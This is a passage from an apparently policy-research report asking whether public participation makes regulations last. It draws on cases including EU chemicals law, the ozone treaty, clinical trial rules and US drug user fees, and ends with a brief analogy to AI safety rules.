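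The European Commission published a draft of its chemicals rules in May 2003 and invited comments online for eight weeks. It received more than 6,000 comments, a very large response for a European consultation at the time. The political scientist Thomas Persson, who later analysed them, found that business was much better represented than environmental and consumer groups, and large countries better than small ones.

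The Commission demanded much less of industry in its formal proposal of October 2003. It exempted polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, from registration and required full safety reports only for substances above ten tonnes a year. Its estimate of the chemical industry's direct costs over eleven years fell from nearly €13 billion to €2.3 billion. Parliament and the member states later reduced the test data required for most substances between one and ten tonnes. But comments were only one source of pressure. In September 2003 the leaders of Britain, France and Germany had written jointly to the Commission's president in defence of the industry, and the American government also lobbied against the draft. Industry might have won most of these concessions without any public consultation.

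The central principle survived the bargaining, became law in December 2006 and has stayed in force. Companies registered the highest-volume substances by 2010 and the rest by 2018, about 21,500 in all. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a challenge from companies that objected to registering the building blocks of polymers. The rule became somewhat stricter in 2020, when the Commission required the European Chemicals Agency to check at least 20% of registration files, up from 5%.

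Compliance has been the weak point. In 2018 the agency found important safety information missing from 211 of the 286 files it checked. It tends to pick suspicious files, so the overall rate is probably lower, but Germany's risk assessment institute found that about a third of the files on high-volume chemicals fell short of the requirements. Despite the principle of "no data, no market", companies that registered on time could often keep selling while the agency chased them for the missing data.

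In 2020 the Commission promised to revise REACH, and environmental groups hoped for stricter rules. Early plans included registering some polymers, which would have reversed one of the concessions of 2003. The Commission postponed the proposal several times. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version in September 2025. Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation* reports that member states pressed for the revision the next month, and that the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, could give them no timetable. Roswall dropped the revision in April 2026. AFP's *EU drops plans to revise chemical rules* attributes the decision to the industry's high energy costs and competition from Asia.

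Dropping the revision left the existing duties in place, so it was not a rollback. But it lets the law drift, because gaps that officials identified years ago stay open. Some changes may still come through a committee procedure. According to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*, this procedure lets the Commission make minor amendments without its co-legislators, the Parliament and the member states. That process is much narrower than the one that produced the law.

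The EU has meanwhile moved faster to loosen related rules. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a package that it expected to save industry at least €363 million a year (Armangau, 2025, *Brussels raises consumer concerns with plans to ease rules for chemical sector*). Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on it in June 2026. It covers labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers, according to the European Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026), and leaves the general duty to register in place.

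Britain's law came out of the same consultation, because Britain copied REACH when it left the EU's system in 2021. Companies then had to supply their data again to a British regulator, and in 2023 the government postponed the deadlines for full data to between 2026 and 2030. Differences in participation can't explain why Britain relaxed its timetable, since the two laws shared a history up to 2021, but the cost of repeating the paperwork can. In the EU, companies had already paid for their data by 2018, and repeal would have helped competitors who had not.

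### How the ozone treaty caught its cheats

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. It mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. The original text only required rich countries to halve their use, and neither China nor India joined at first.

From about 1989 the parties to the Montreal Protocol relied on committees of technical experts, many of them from companies that used CFCs, to advise on where substitutes would work. An electronics firm that cleaned circuit boards with CFCs was willing to use any cleaner that did the job. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, credits these committees with much of the treaty's later tightening, because their members solved practical problems while assessing them. The committees also reviewed requests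 for exemptions, such as for asthma inhalers, which kept the exemptions small.

Developing countries gained power over decisions under the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching from ozone-depleting chemicals. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the fund's executive committee, and a contested vote needs a majority in each group. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every country is now a party.

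The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries both a say in its terms and money to help them comply, so it is hard to say which persuaded governments to join. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. But developing countries obtained the money by bargaining for it, so their participation at least shaped the terms that made the treaty attractive.

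The Montreal Protocol has an excellent record on three of the four parts of durability. It has stayed in force since 1989, no country has left, and the parties have tightened it repeatedly. They can bring forward the phase-out dates of gases already covered without every parliament ratifying the change. In 2016 they added hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The fourth part, survival in court, is hardly a test because no court can annul a treaty between states.

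Some producers probably broke the treaty. It required all production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, to end by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, and that the gas was probably coming from new production in eastern Asia. Governments report their own production under the treaty, and none had reported any new CFC-11.

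Weeks later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11, mostly because it was cheaper and made better foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei. Too few stations cover the rest of the world to show where the remainder came from.

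China inspected foam makers, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes a year between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the increase. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. The violation had lasted more than five years before anyone outside the trade proved it, but it ended within about two years of its discovery.

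Wide participation did not prevent this evasion. Governments and large companies had shaped the treaty, but small foam workshops broke it. Nobody had asked the workshops' owners for their views, whereas the chamber of commerce in the Vietnamese chemicals experiment had asked firms for theirs. Asking might not have helped much, since the banned gas saved the workshops money. Independent air measurements revealed the violations, and the Chinese government could not easily dispute the readings. Participation may have helped afterwards, when China responded as a member with a reputation to protect. It had a seat on the fund's committee and had accepted large payments to close its CFC factories.

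### The code the chemical industry wrote for itself

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared new laws, and their trade association launched Responsible Care at the end of the decade. Nash's study of trade association codes found that associations imposed them where citizens and government thought an industry untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Responsible Care had six codes covering 106 management practices, such as preventing pollution and talking to neighbours. A panel of outsiders advised the companies, but the companies decided what went into the codes. Members had to sign up to the codes, but at first the association neither checked their progress independently nor expelled members that fell behind.

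King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed about 3,600 American chemical plants, belonging to some 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that federal law requires. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and line of business, and examined whether the plant was improving.

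Companies that joined were dirtier than those that stayed out, possibly because firms with bad reputations had more to gain. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, and King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The study doesn't prove that joining slowed companies' improvement, because it relied on what companies reported and members differed from non-members in ways the data may not capture. It also doesn't support the claim that the codes sped improvement up.

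Later work, using a method designed to account for firms choosing whether to join, similarly found no evidence that the programme led participating firms' plants to cut their pollution. In several versions of the analysis, those plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to output, rose by 7–9% compared with other plants, while the average plant was cutting its figure by about 6% a year.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman replied that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The association later required independent certification of members' management systems. Responsible Care has lasted for more than thirty-five years, and its written requirements have become stricter. At first it demanded so little that its members had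 no reason to challenge it in court or abolish it.

A comparison of industry codes suggests that sanctions explain this better than narrow participation does. Lenox and Jennifer Nash studied four programmes that trade associations had written for their own members. Responsible Care attracted relatively dirty firms, while a forestry programme whose association had expelled members for breaking the rules attracted relatively clean ones. Companies had written both codes. When AI companies write their own safety policies, outsiders can likewise ask what happens to a company that breaks its policy, as well as who helped to draft it.

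## Have medicines rules made with narrow participation lasted?

Academic researchers often blame the troubles of the EU's Clinical Trials Directive on how little say they had in it. The EU adopted the Directive in 2001, and it took effect in May 2004. It required an ethics committee and a national regulator to approve every drug trial before it started, and researchers to follow common standards known as good clinical practice. These rules applied equally to companies testing new medicines and to universities, hospitals and charities comparing medicines that doctors already used.

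McMahon, Conway and colleagues (2009) argued in *The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations* that the duties suited only pharmaceutical companies. In their view, lawmakers plainly had that industry in mind and borrowed standards from a guideline for companies seeking to sell a new drug in several countries.

It is less clear that officials shut academics out. Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles observed in *The Clinical Trials Directive* (2006) that industry was used to intervening early in lawmaking, whereas universities and public research bodies took longer to agree on a response. The academics' Save European Research campaign was under way in 2004, three years after lawmakers settled the text. Perhaps nobody invited academics, or they noticed too late.

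### What happened to clinical trials

In *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)369* (2012), the European Commission conceded that the Directive was arguably the most heavily criticised EU law on medicines, with complaints from patients, industry and academics. The table combines figures from the memorandum, McMahon and colleagues, and a European Parliament summary.

| Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
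| New trials a year at EORTC, a European cancer research network | 38 in 2001, 19 in 2004, 7 in 2005 | McMahon and colleagues |
| Applications to run trials in the EU | Down 25% from 2007 to 2011 | European Commission |
| Average delay before a trial starts | Up 90%, to 152 days | European Parliament |
| Staff that companies need to get trials approved | Up 107% | European Commission |
| Administrative costs of non-commercial trials | Up 98% | European Commission |
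| Companies' insurance fees | Up 800% | European Commission |

The fall in trial numbers probably overstates the Directive's effect. EORTC's count had already halved by 2004, the year the Directive took effect, although some researchers may have held back in anticipation. The 25% fall in applications starts from 2007, three years after the change, and spans the financial crisis. The Parliament's summary also warns against blaming the Directive alone. The cost increases are harder to attribute to other causes, since the Commission measured them against costs before the Directive.

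Some researchers arranged their work to stay outside the new rules without breaking them. *Pan-European Sarcoma Trials* records a meeting of bone and soft-tissue cancer specialists who were extending old studies to avoid starting new ones. In Germany, the number of open studies comparing treatments for childhood cancer fell from 33 in 2002 to 2 in 2017, according to figures in *Academic treatment optimization studies in oncology and internal medicine*. Over the same years, doctors set up many more registries, which record how patients fare but don't assign them to treatments.

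### Poor procedure or poor design?

The Directive's main fault was its design rather than its exclusion of academics, since companies suffered too. They needed twice as many staff to get trials approved and paid nine times as much for insurance. An EU directive sets aims that each country then writes into its own law, and Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles found that the laws of eight countries still differed on which studies the rules covered. A trial in several countries needed a separate application in each. In the United States, a researcher filed one dossier on an unapproved drug and added later trials to it as amendments.

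Other faults look more like the result of a lack of consultation. The Directive required a single sponsor to take responsibility for a trial in every country, which a multinational company can do much more easily than a university hospital. Sponsors also had to supply the medicines free, a heavy cost for academics testing combinations of expensive drugs. Of the eight countries, only Italy and Belgium had passed laws that recognised the value of non-commercial trials.

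But warnings did not always help. Doctors warned before the Directive took effect that its consent rules would block many trials in emergency medicine, where patients may be unconscious and have no relatives present, but Britain did not fix its version until 2006. Sometimes the problem was how a rule was applied, rather than its text or the process that produced it. The British regulator told McMahon and colleagues that the industry guideline was not legally binding in the UK, but auditors were holding academic trial centres to it anyway.

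The Commission consulted much more fully on the replacement. It held a conference in 2007 and thirteen-week public consultations in 2009 and 2011. Langhof, Lander and Strech (2016), in *Input analysis for two public consultations on the EU Clinical Trials Regulation*, counted 198 respondents. Universities and other non-profit bodies sent the most replies in both rounds (32, then 36), slightly ahead of industry in the second. Patient organisations sent only 3 in the first round and 12 in the second.

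Regulation 536/2014 applies directly in every member state. A sponsor files one application through one website, and one country leads the assessment for the others. Trials that add little risk to normal care face lighter rules, and several organisations can share a sponsor's duties. Among the responses that Langhof and colleagues sampled, most that discussed joint assessment supported it. However, the Commission had suggested the idea, and the researchers could not tell how it had used the responses.

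Objections to the 2012 draft are easier to link to a change in the final law. The draft did not mention ethics committees by name. *New Proposal for a Regulation on Clinical Trials*, by ISDB, a network of independent journals on medicines, criticized the draft as "deregulation under the guise of 'simplification'". The final law requires an ethics committee to review each trial.

The Regulation passed in 2014 but took effect only in January 2022, because its start depended on the website, which took years to build. So the Directive stayed in force for almost eighteen years, although hardly anyone it governed liked it. Replacing it required new EU legislation, which is slow whether or not a rule is popular. The Regulation is too new to compare with the Directive, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Regulation to speed up approvals.

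### The club behind the guideline

The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) produced the guideline on good clinical practice. Regulators and industry associations from the EU, Japan and the United States founded the ICH in 1990 so that companies would not have to repeat tests for each market. Each region had two seats, one for a regulator and one for an industry body, and patients, doctors and academic researchers had none.

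An ICH guideline has no legal force until a regulator adopts it, so any of the three founding regulators could have wrecked the arrangement by setting different rules. None did, since each had helped write the guidelines and could refuse terms it disliked. Companies complied because regulators could otherwise reject their data.

In 2005 David Grimes and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet*, called the 1996 Good Clinical Practice guideline a "bronze standard" because it rested on informal agreement rather than research. McMahon and colleagues later found no evidence that its paperwork had improved the care of people in trials. They cited an estimate that each query about an entry in a trial's data cost $150, and argued that checking a sample of the data would work better.

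In 2015 ICH became the International Council for Harmonisation, an association under Swiss law. It opened membership to other regulators and global industry bodies but left final adoption of guidelines to regulators alone. China joined in 2017, and ICH now has more than twenty members. Patient groups and universities still cannot be members.

In 2016 more than a hundred researchers from 22 countries wrote an open letter asking ICH to rethink its guideline for clinical trials. ICH made modest changes that year and then began a full revision. It consulted academics, released draft principles in 2021, invited comments on the whole text in 2023 and finished the main text in January 2025. Under the new version, sponsors should match their checks to the risks of the trial and concentrate on the data that matter, which is close to what the critics had wanted. ICH's narrow membership did not stop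 the guideline from lasting, but it made academics wait about twenty years for this change.

### The industry that pays its regulator

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992 allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, to charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In return, the FDA promised to finish most reviews by target dates. Woodcock and Junod's *PDUFA Lays the Foundation* traces government interest in these fees back to the 1950s. Drug companies resisted them until 1992, when they won a guarantee that the fees would add to the FDA's public funding and not replace it. The fees were adopted only after the industry consented, and they have now lasted 34 years.

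The programme brought much faster reviews. The average review took more than 29 months in 1992, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), and the median is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. The Chamber was lobbying to renew the programme, but Yale researchers who want to reform it give the same figure for 1992.

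The Prescription Drug User Fee Act expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it six times, most recently in 2022 (BIO, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background*, 2026). The expiry date makes this law harder to end, unlike most expiry dates, because fees supplied over 70% of the FDA's budget for human drugs in 2025 and losing them would cripple the agency.

The FDA and the industry negotiate each renewal of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in private and send Congress a letter listing what the agency will do with the fees. Since 2003 the FDA has also had to meet patient and consumer groups during the talks. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*, found minutes of 22 such meetings over three renewals and described the meetings as mainly listening sessions built around FDA staff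 presentations. In the latest series, 45 of 54 participants had financial, leadership or working ties to the pharmaceutical industry.

The current round looks similar. Orelli (2026) reported in *BIO 2026* that industry representatives spoke of 127 negotiating sessions with the FDA. The agency held seven consultation meetings with everyone else. The FDA's (2026) minutes of the sixth meeting record complaints that independent researchers could not attend its meetings with industry and that the agreement had no measures of public health. The seventh was a half-hour call in which the FDA confirmed that the negotiations were over.

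The industry's influence on the text is easier to trace. Officials had wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a drug on people abroad. In April 2026, BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based 'America First' PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that negotiators had replaced this with a fee cut of about $2 million for running those first tests in the United States. The draft published in August kept the discount and set it at half the application fee, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

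The programme has also outlasted hostility at the top of government. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had spoken out against user fees (Hayes 2025, *Yale experts urge reforming*), but the administration set aside its unease and negotiated. The FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, and the present law expires at the end of that September. In November 2026 a senior FDA official did not expect the midterm elections to affect the renewal (RAPS, *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

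### What AIDS activists won

In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters near Washington to demand faster access to AIDS drugs, and police arrested about 180 of them. The activists had some power over the research, because researchers could not run reliable trials without participants' cooperation. Steven Epstein's history *Impure Science* describes trial participants who had their pills analysed to find out whether they were taking a placebo, and who shared real drugs with others.

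Officials began to bring activists into meetings about how to test and approve drugs. In 1992 the FDA used notice and comment to create accelerated approval. This let the agency approve a drug for a serious disease if it improved an early sign, such as an immune cell count, that was reasonably likely to predict longer or better lives. The company then had to run further trials to confirm the benefit. People with AIDS had influenced the policy early, while most of the public, including patients with other diseases, played little part.

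Accelerated approval has lasted ever since. Congress put it into statute and broadened it in 2012, and by the end of 2021 the FDA had used it for 278 drug applications, most of them for cancer. Its weak point was the promise to run confirming trials, because a company already selling a drug had little reason to hurry a study that might end the sales. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of the 278 had unfinished confirming trials, and 35 of those had missed a planned completion date.

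Some of the activists had foreseen this. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of the AIDS protests, infuriated other activists by urging the FDA not to rush approval of a new type of HIV drug without a larger trial. Taking part had not committed all the activists to supporting the result, and those who now wanted stricter evidence knew the system well because they had helped to change it.

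Pressure to tighten the rules came mainly from two drugs. In 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although its outside advisers had voted overwhelmingly that the evidence was inadequate, and the maker priced it at $56,000 a year. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019 but stayed on sale until 2023 while its maker contested withdrawal.

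In December 2022, Congress made accelerated approval stricter but kept the pathway. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug this way, companies must report progress every six months, and the agency can withdraw a drug more quickly. The House had put similar provisions into that year's bill to renew user fees. Congressional leaders dropped them in September to pass the fees on time, then added them to that December's spending law.

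### Is it enough to include those who could wreck a rule?

These histories suggest that a rule can last without the wider public's participation if everyone able to make it fail has a part in making it. User fees are the best evidence, because the industry's power to block them was clear long before 1992. ICH also supports this, and the Clinical Trials Directive does so in a more limited way. Academics had no power to repeal the directive, and it stayed in force, but they could stop running trials, so it failed at one of its aims, speeding up research.

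One weakness of this idea is that people usually identify the groups able to wreck a rule only after the damage is done. If the academic trials had carried on as before, nobody would have listed universities among the groups the Directive needed. Another is that groups that take part may still oppose the result. Asbestos manufacturers cross-examined EPA officials for days and still went to court. Drug companies accepted user fees because the terms suited them, so the bargain may protect the programme more than their participation does.

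Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022), in *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, reviewed every renewal of the Act and concluded that most of the policy changes in those renewals favoured industry, by lowering standards, shortening reviews or giving companies a larger part in FDA decisions. Each renewal is urgent and needs the industry's agreement, so companies can attach other requests to it. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Comments to the FDA about the Eighth Reauthorization*, calls for public money to replace nearly all the fees.

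There is evidence that outsiders gained as well. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, an early economic study, estimated that the programme was worth $11–13 billion to producers and $5–19 billion to consumers, and that quicker access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. The range for consumers is wide because it was unclear how much companies could charge. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues later found more safety problems in drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline, a result that FDA staff disputed. David Kessler, the commissioner who helped to set up the fees, thinks they have strengthened the agency on balance, but in an interview for POGO's *FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached* he warned of "subtle biases".

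The Yale researchers propose a smaller change than Public Citizen does. They would let patient and consumer representatives into the negotiations and have the FDA publish its answers to comments on the draft letter. Hayes quotes them admitting that openness could slow the talks but replying that closed talks have run late too. The FDA still negotiated the 2027 renewal in private, so nobody yet knows whether the industry would agree to the same bargain with others present.

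## What else decides whether a rule lasts?

The drug user fees have lasted even though the public had little say in them, while the Clean Power Plan never took effect despite millions of public comments. The regulator's dependence on the fees and the plan's weak legal basis explain these outcomes at least as well as participation does. Any judgment about the effect of participation should therefore account for the rule's legal form, later elections and the money at stake.

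### How long American laws and programmes survive

Political scientists use survival analysis, a method borrowed from medicine, to study what makes laws last. They follow each law from the day it passes and estimate its hazard, the chance that it ends in a given period if it has lasted until then.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) studied how long federal domestic programmes last, using those that began between 1971 and 2003. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) reports their finding that a spending programme has about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years, after which the risk slowly declines. The risk is higher when the Congress that inherits a programme differs in party from the one that created it. In an interview for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik said a young programme has a 4–5% chance each year of either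 ending or changing into something else. At those rates, about 10% of programmes would end within a decade, and between a third and two-fifths would end or change form.

Jordan Ragusa studied laws instead of programmes, using a standard list of landmark laws from 1951 to 2006. He counted a law as repealed if Congress formally removed at least one of its original provisions. According to his summary, LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010), the risk of repeal was highest about ten years after a law passed. It also depended on later political conditions. The risk was 25% lower under divided government, when different parties control the presidency and Congress or its two chambers, and 20% lower while the party that had passed the law still held at least one chamber.

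Ragusa then applied his model to the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Democrats had just passed. He estimated a 52% chance that the next Congress would repeal at least one provision if Republicans won only the House, and a 69% chance for the Congress after that if Republicans won the White House and both chambers in 2012. These figures are high mainly because the law had about 1,300 provisions. Republicans won only the House, and in 2011 Congress repealed a tax-reporting requirement that some Democrats already disliked. In 2017, when Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers, they failed to repeal the law but cut its penalty for being uninsured to zero.

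Counting only complete repeals would therefore miss much of the damage. Scheffler (2024) points out that Congress and the courts have removed or scaled back several of the Act's most consequential provisions, some before they took effect. He attributes this partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", choices that helped the law pass but made it easier to undo.

### Do broad coalitions write lasting laws?

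A law that needs votes from both parties is the closest thing in Congress to a rule with wide participation, at least among politicians. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) measured how long significant laws went before a later Congress amended them. Laws written by diverse coalitions were amended sooner than laws written by strong, unified ones. Divided government at the time of passage made early amendment more likely, as did ideological distance between the House and Senate.

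Ragusa found the opposite, that divided government produced more durable laws, though the difference appeared only when he followed the laws for long enough. The two studies may conflict because they measure different things. A compromise leaves both parties with clauses they would like to revise, so amendments come early, but it also gives both a reason not to repeal the whole law. Maltzman and Shipan also counted amendments that strengthened a law, so early amendment in their data does not always mean a rollback.

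The size of the majority that passes a law also seems to matter. Patashnik and Zelizer cite Maltzman and Shipan's finding that Congress is more likely to amend a law that many members voted against. But a large majority doesn't guarantee that a law will last. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to add prescription drugs and other benefits to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and to charge them for the additions. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the top premium of $800, which only the richest owed. Support collapsed, even among the poorer people who stood to gain most. AARP, the largest organisation of older Americans, had backed the law but could not persuade its members to support it. Congress repealed the law 16 months after passing it.

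Policies that pass narrowly can also last a very long time. *How long do policy changes matter*, a summary of research on close referendums, compares policies that barely passed with policies that barely failed. After 100 years, just under 80% of those that passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that failed. Chance largely decides the outcome of a close vote, so the gap is good evidence that becoming law in itself makes a policy last. Both groups of policies went to a public vote, so participation cannot explain the difference.

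### Elections and legal form

In later work with Nate Birkhead, Ragusa examined every bill introduced in Congress over sixty years and found that repeals were less likely to pass than any other kind. In *Undoing Past Policies* (2025), Ragusa explains that sponsors of a new law can win votes by adjusting its contents or trading favours, while sponsors of a repeal can offer only a return to the old law and will face opposition from the groups that benefit from the current one.

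Successful repeals tended to come when the majority party was united and had recently won power after many years in opposition, which left it with a backlog of laws to undo. The Republicans who took Congress in 1994 fit this pattern, and in the following years they repealed the national speed limit and the main federal cash welfare programme. Control of the whole government was, by itself, a weak predictor of repeal. Ragusa and Birkhead also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. If that is right, a good record protects a law less than its supporters might hope.

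The histories of environmental rules mostly fit this account. A change of party in government preceded the repeal of the Clean Power Plan, the cut to Bears Ears and the promise to scrap Germany's heating law. But other rules survived the same elections. The first Trump administration, for example, left the endangerment finding in place. Elections determine whether the people in power want to undo a rule, but its legal form affects how hard that is. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, while repealing a statute takes a new act of Congress.

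European climate policy offers a rough comparison of how long different legal forms last. Jordan and Moore counted 58 EU measures on emissions, energy efficiency and renewable energy adopted between 1992 and 2019, of which 48 were still in force in 2019. Among the measures adopted before 2015, only three lasted less than five years, and all three were voluntary agreements, on the energy use of dishwashers, televisions and water heaters. The only measure aimed mainly at greenhouse gases to disappear was also a voluntary agreement, with carmakers, which the EU replaced with binding limits in 2009. Voluntary agreements were therefore less durable, but losing one did not always reduce public protection.

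### How reforms create their own defenders

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik followed several American reforms for years after they passed and concluded that reforms last when they break up the old arrangement of interests and institutions around a policy and give people reasons to build on the new one. Firms then invest on the assumption that the reform will stay, and those hurt by it adapt or go out of business. Eventually, repeal would put more money at risk than it would restore.

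Airline deregulation is his clearest example of success. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American air fares and routes and shielded airlines from competition. Most large airlines opposed ending this system. Congress freed the market and set a date for abolishing the board, so the airlines lost the agency that might have restored their protection. They rebuilt their networks around hub airports, new carriers entered, and within a few years a return to fixed fares would have hurt many of the firms that had once wanted them.

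Members of both parties supported the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which cut tax rates in exchange for closing loopholes. But Congress kept its old way of writing tax bills, so lobbyists could ask the same committees every year to restore their exemptions, and the loopholes gradually returned. Even George H. W. Bush, who was vice president when the Act passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president.

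The federal purchasing reforms of the 1990s had a more mixed record. According to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008), they won over many civil servants and some new technology suppliers. But the old interest groups remained, and members of Congress still gained more from exposing scandals than from letting officials take risks.

Political scientists call this wider process policy feedback, meaning that a policy changes the politics around it. Most research on it concerns pensions and other benefits, whose recipients know what they would lose. Regulation is different, according to *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of Jordan and Moore's *Durable by Design?*, because it usually imposes large costs on a few firms and spreads its benefits thinly over everyone else, so it creates opponents more readily than defenders. AI safety rules distribute costs and benefits in the same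 way. Jordan and Moore also complain that researchers tend to start from policies that lasted and work backwards, which leaves out policies that failed to build support.

Lawmakers can try to design around the problem, for instance by setting standards that make firms invest early. The EU's chemicals law did this with its data requirements, perhaps by accident. Patashnik and Zelizer add that such rules can also last if they create a business for somebody. For AI, those businesses might be auditors and testing firms whose income depends on the rule.

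### The clean energy credits that Congress cut

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was a strong test of policy feedback. Democrats passed it without any Republican votes, and its tax credits rewarded companies for investing in clean energy. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) treats it as a "most likely case" for winning votes because it promised early benefits at little direct cost.

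The benefits also went where they should have won the law the most political support. Republican-held districts were due to receive 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs, according to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate*. In January 2025, Mihan and Fankhauser identified 32 Republican representatives who might resist full repeal in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies*. An energy consultant quoted in Semafor's *Congress is about to put Biden's climate strategy to the test* said most of the credits would be safe because of the benefits to Republican districts. Ragusa also gave the law a good chance of surviving.

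In July 2025 Congress ended or shortened many of the credits. CSIS judged the result close to a full repeal for wind and solar power. Republicans represented 17 of the 20 districts due to gain most from the manufacturing credit, and The Spokesman-Review reported that all 17 had voted for the bill.

One explanation is that companies had not yet spent much of the money. When House Republicans proposed the cuts, companies had spent only $321 billion of the $843 billion of investment they had announced, according to The Daily Climate's *Republicans push to repeal clean energy tax breaks*. Patashnik's argument is about investments firms have already made, and planned factories don't yet have workers who could object to the cuts. Party loyalty also made the law harder to save. A Republican strategist told The Spokesman-Review that defying the president's first big bill to save a Democratic law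 was out of the question for these members.

Voters did not punish them for it in advance, either. Pike found that the investments had no general effect on the 2024 vote, though some struggling communities moved two to three points towards the Democrats. Research described by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences found that half of Republicans and 81% of Democrats thought green projects helped their local economies. But people struggled to tell who deserved the credit. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* also blames weak efforts to organise the workers who benefited.

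The credits were less than three years old, and the party that opposed them had just won the presidency and both chambers. Ragusa and Birkhead's work had identified laws in their first decade as vulnerable, but it also suggested that this Republican majority would repeal little, since the party had held full power only six years before. Voters in both parties liked the investments and powerful firms profited from them, but neither was enough to protect the credits. The episode counts against any theory that relies on a single protection.

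### Hearing the public or binding the opponents

"Inclusion" can mean that officials invite comment from everyone affected by a rule and take the answers seriously. It can also mean that officials bind the groups that could repeal or evade the rule, by giving them terms they want to keep and something to lose if they walk away.

These approaches lead to different predictions when the public supports a rule and the industry opposes it. Suppose officials could write either an open version, where they hold wide hearings and adopt the strict text that most people want, or a bargained version, where they settle the terms with the firms and offer something in return, such as one national standard in place of many state ones.

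| | If hearing the public makes rules last | If binding opponents makes rules last |
|---|---|---|
| Version more likely to survive a hostile government | Open | Bargained |
| Who fights repeal | Voters and campaign groups | Firms that would lose their side of the bargain |
| Time of greatest danger | When public attention fades | When the bargain stops paying, or new firms arrive that never accepted it |
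| Likely form of weakening | Quiet delays, exemptions and lax enforcement | Concessions at each renewal |

The histories better support binding as the explanation for why rules survive, and the user fees and the international drug guidelines are the clearest cases. The Clean Power Plan had the most comments but no bargain that its main opponents wanted to keep. The Roadless Rule is the best counterexample, because it has lasted even though logging interests never accepted it. However, its survival in court depended more on a few national groups than on the many people who commented.

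Binding groups to a rule can also fail. It reaches only the groups that took part in the negotiations, and the foam workshops that used banned CFC-11 did not. Leaders may be unable to commit their members, as AARP discovered. Firms also keep asking for more, as the business groups behind the 2016 chemicals law have done.

Bringing in more groups can also spread the benefits too thinly for anyone to defend them. Model Cities, an urban renewal programme of the 1960s, was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. To win enough votes, its sponsors made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing the total budget. No district received enough to fight for, and the government merged the programme into another fund a few years later.

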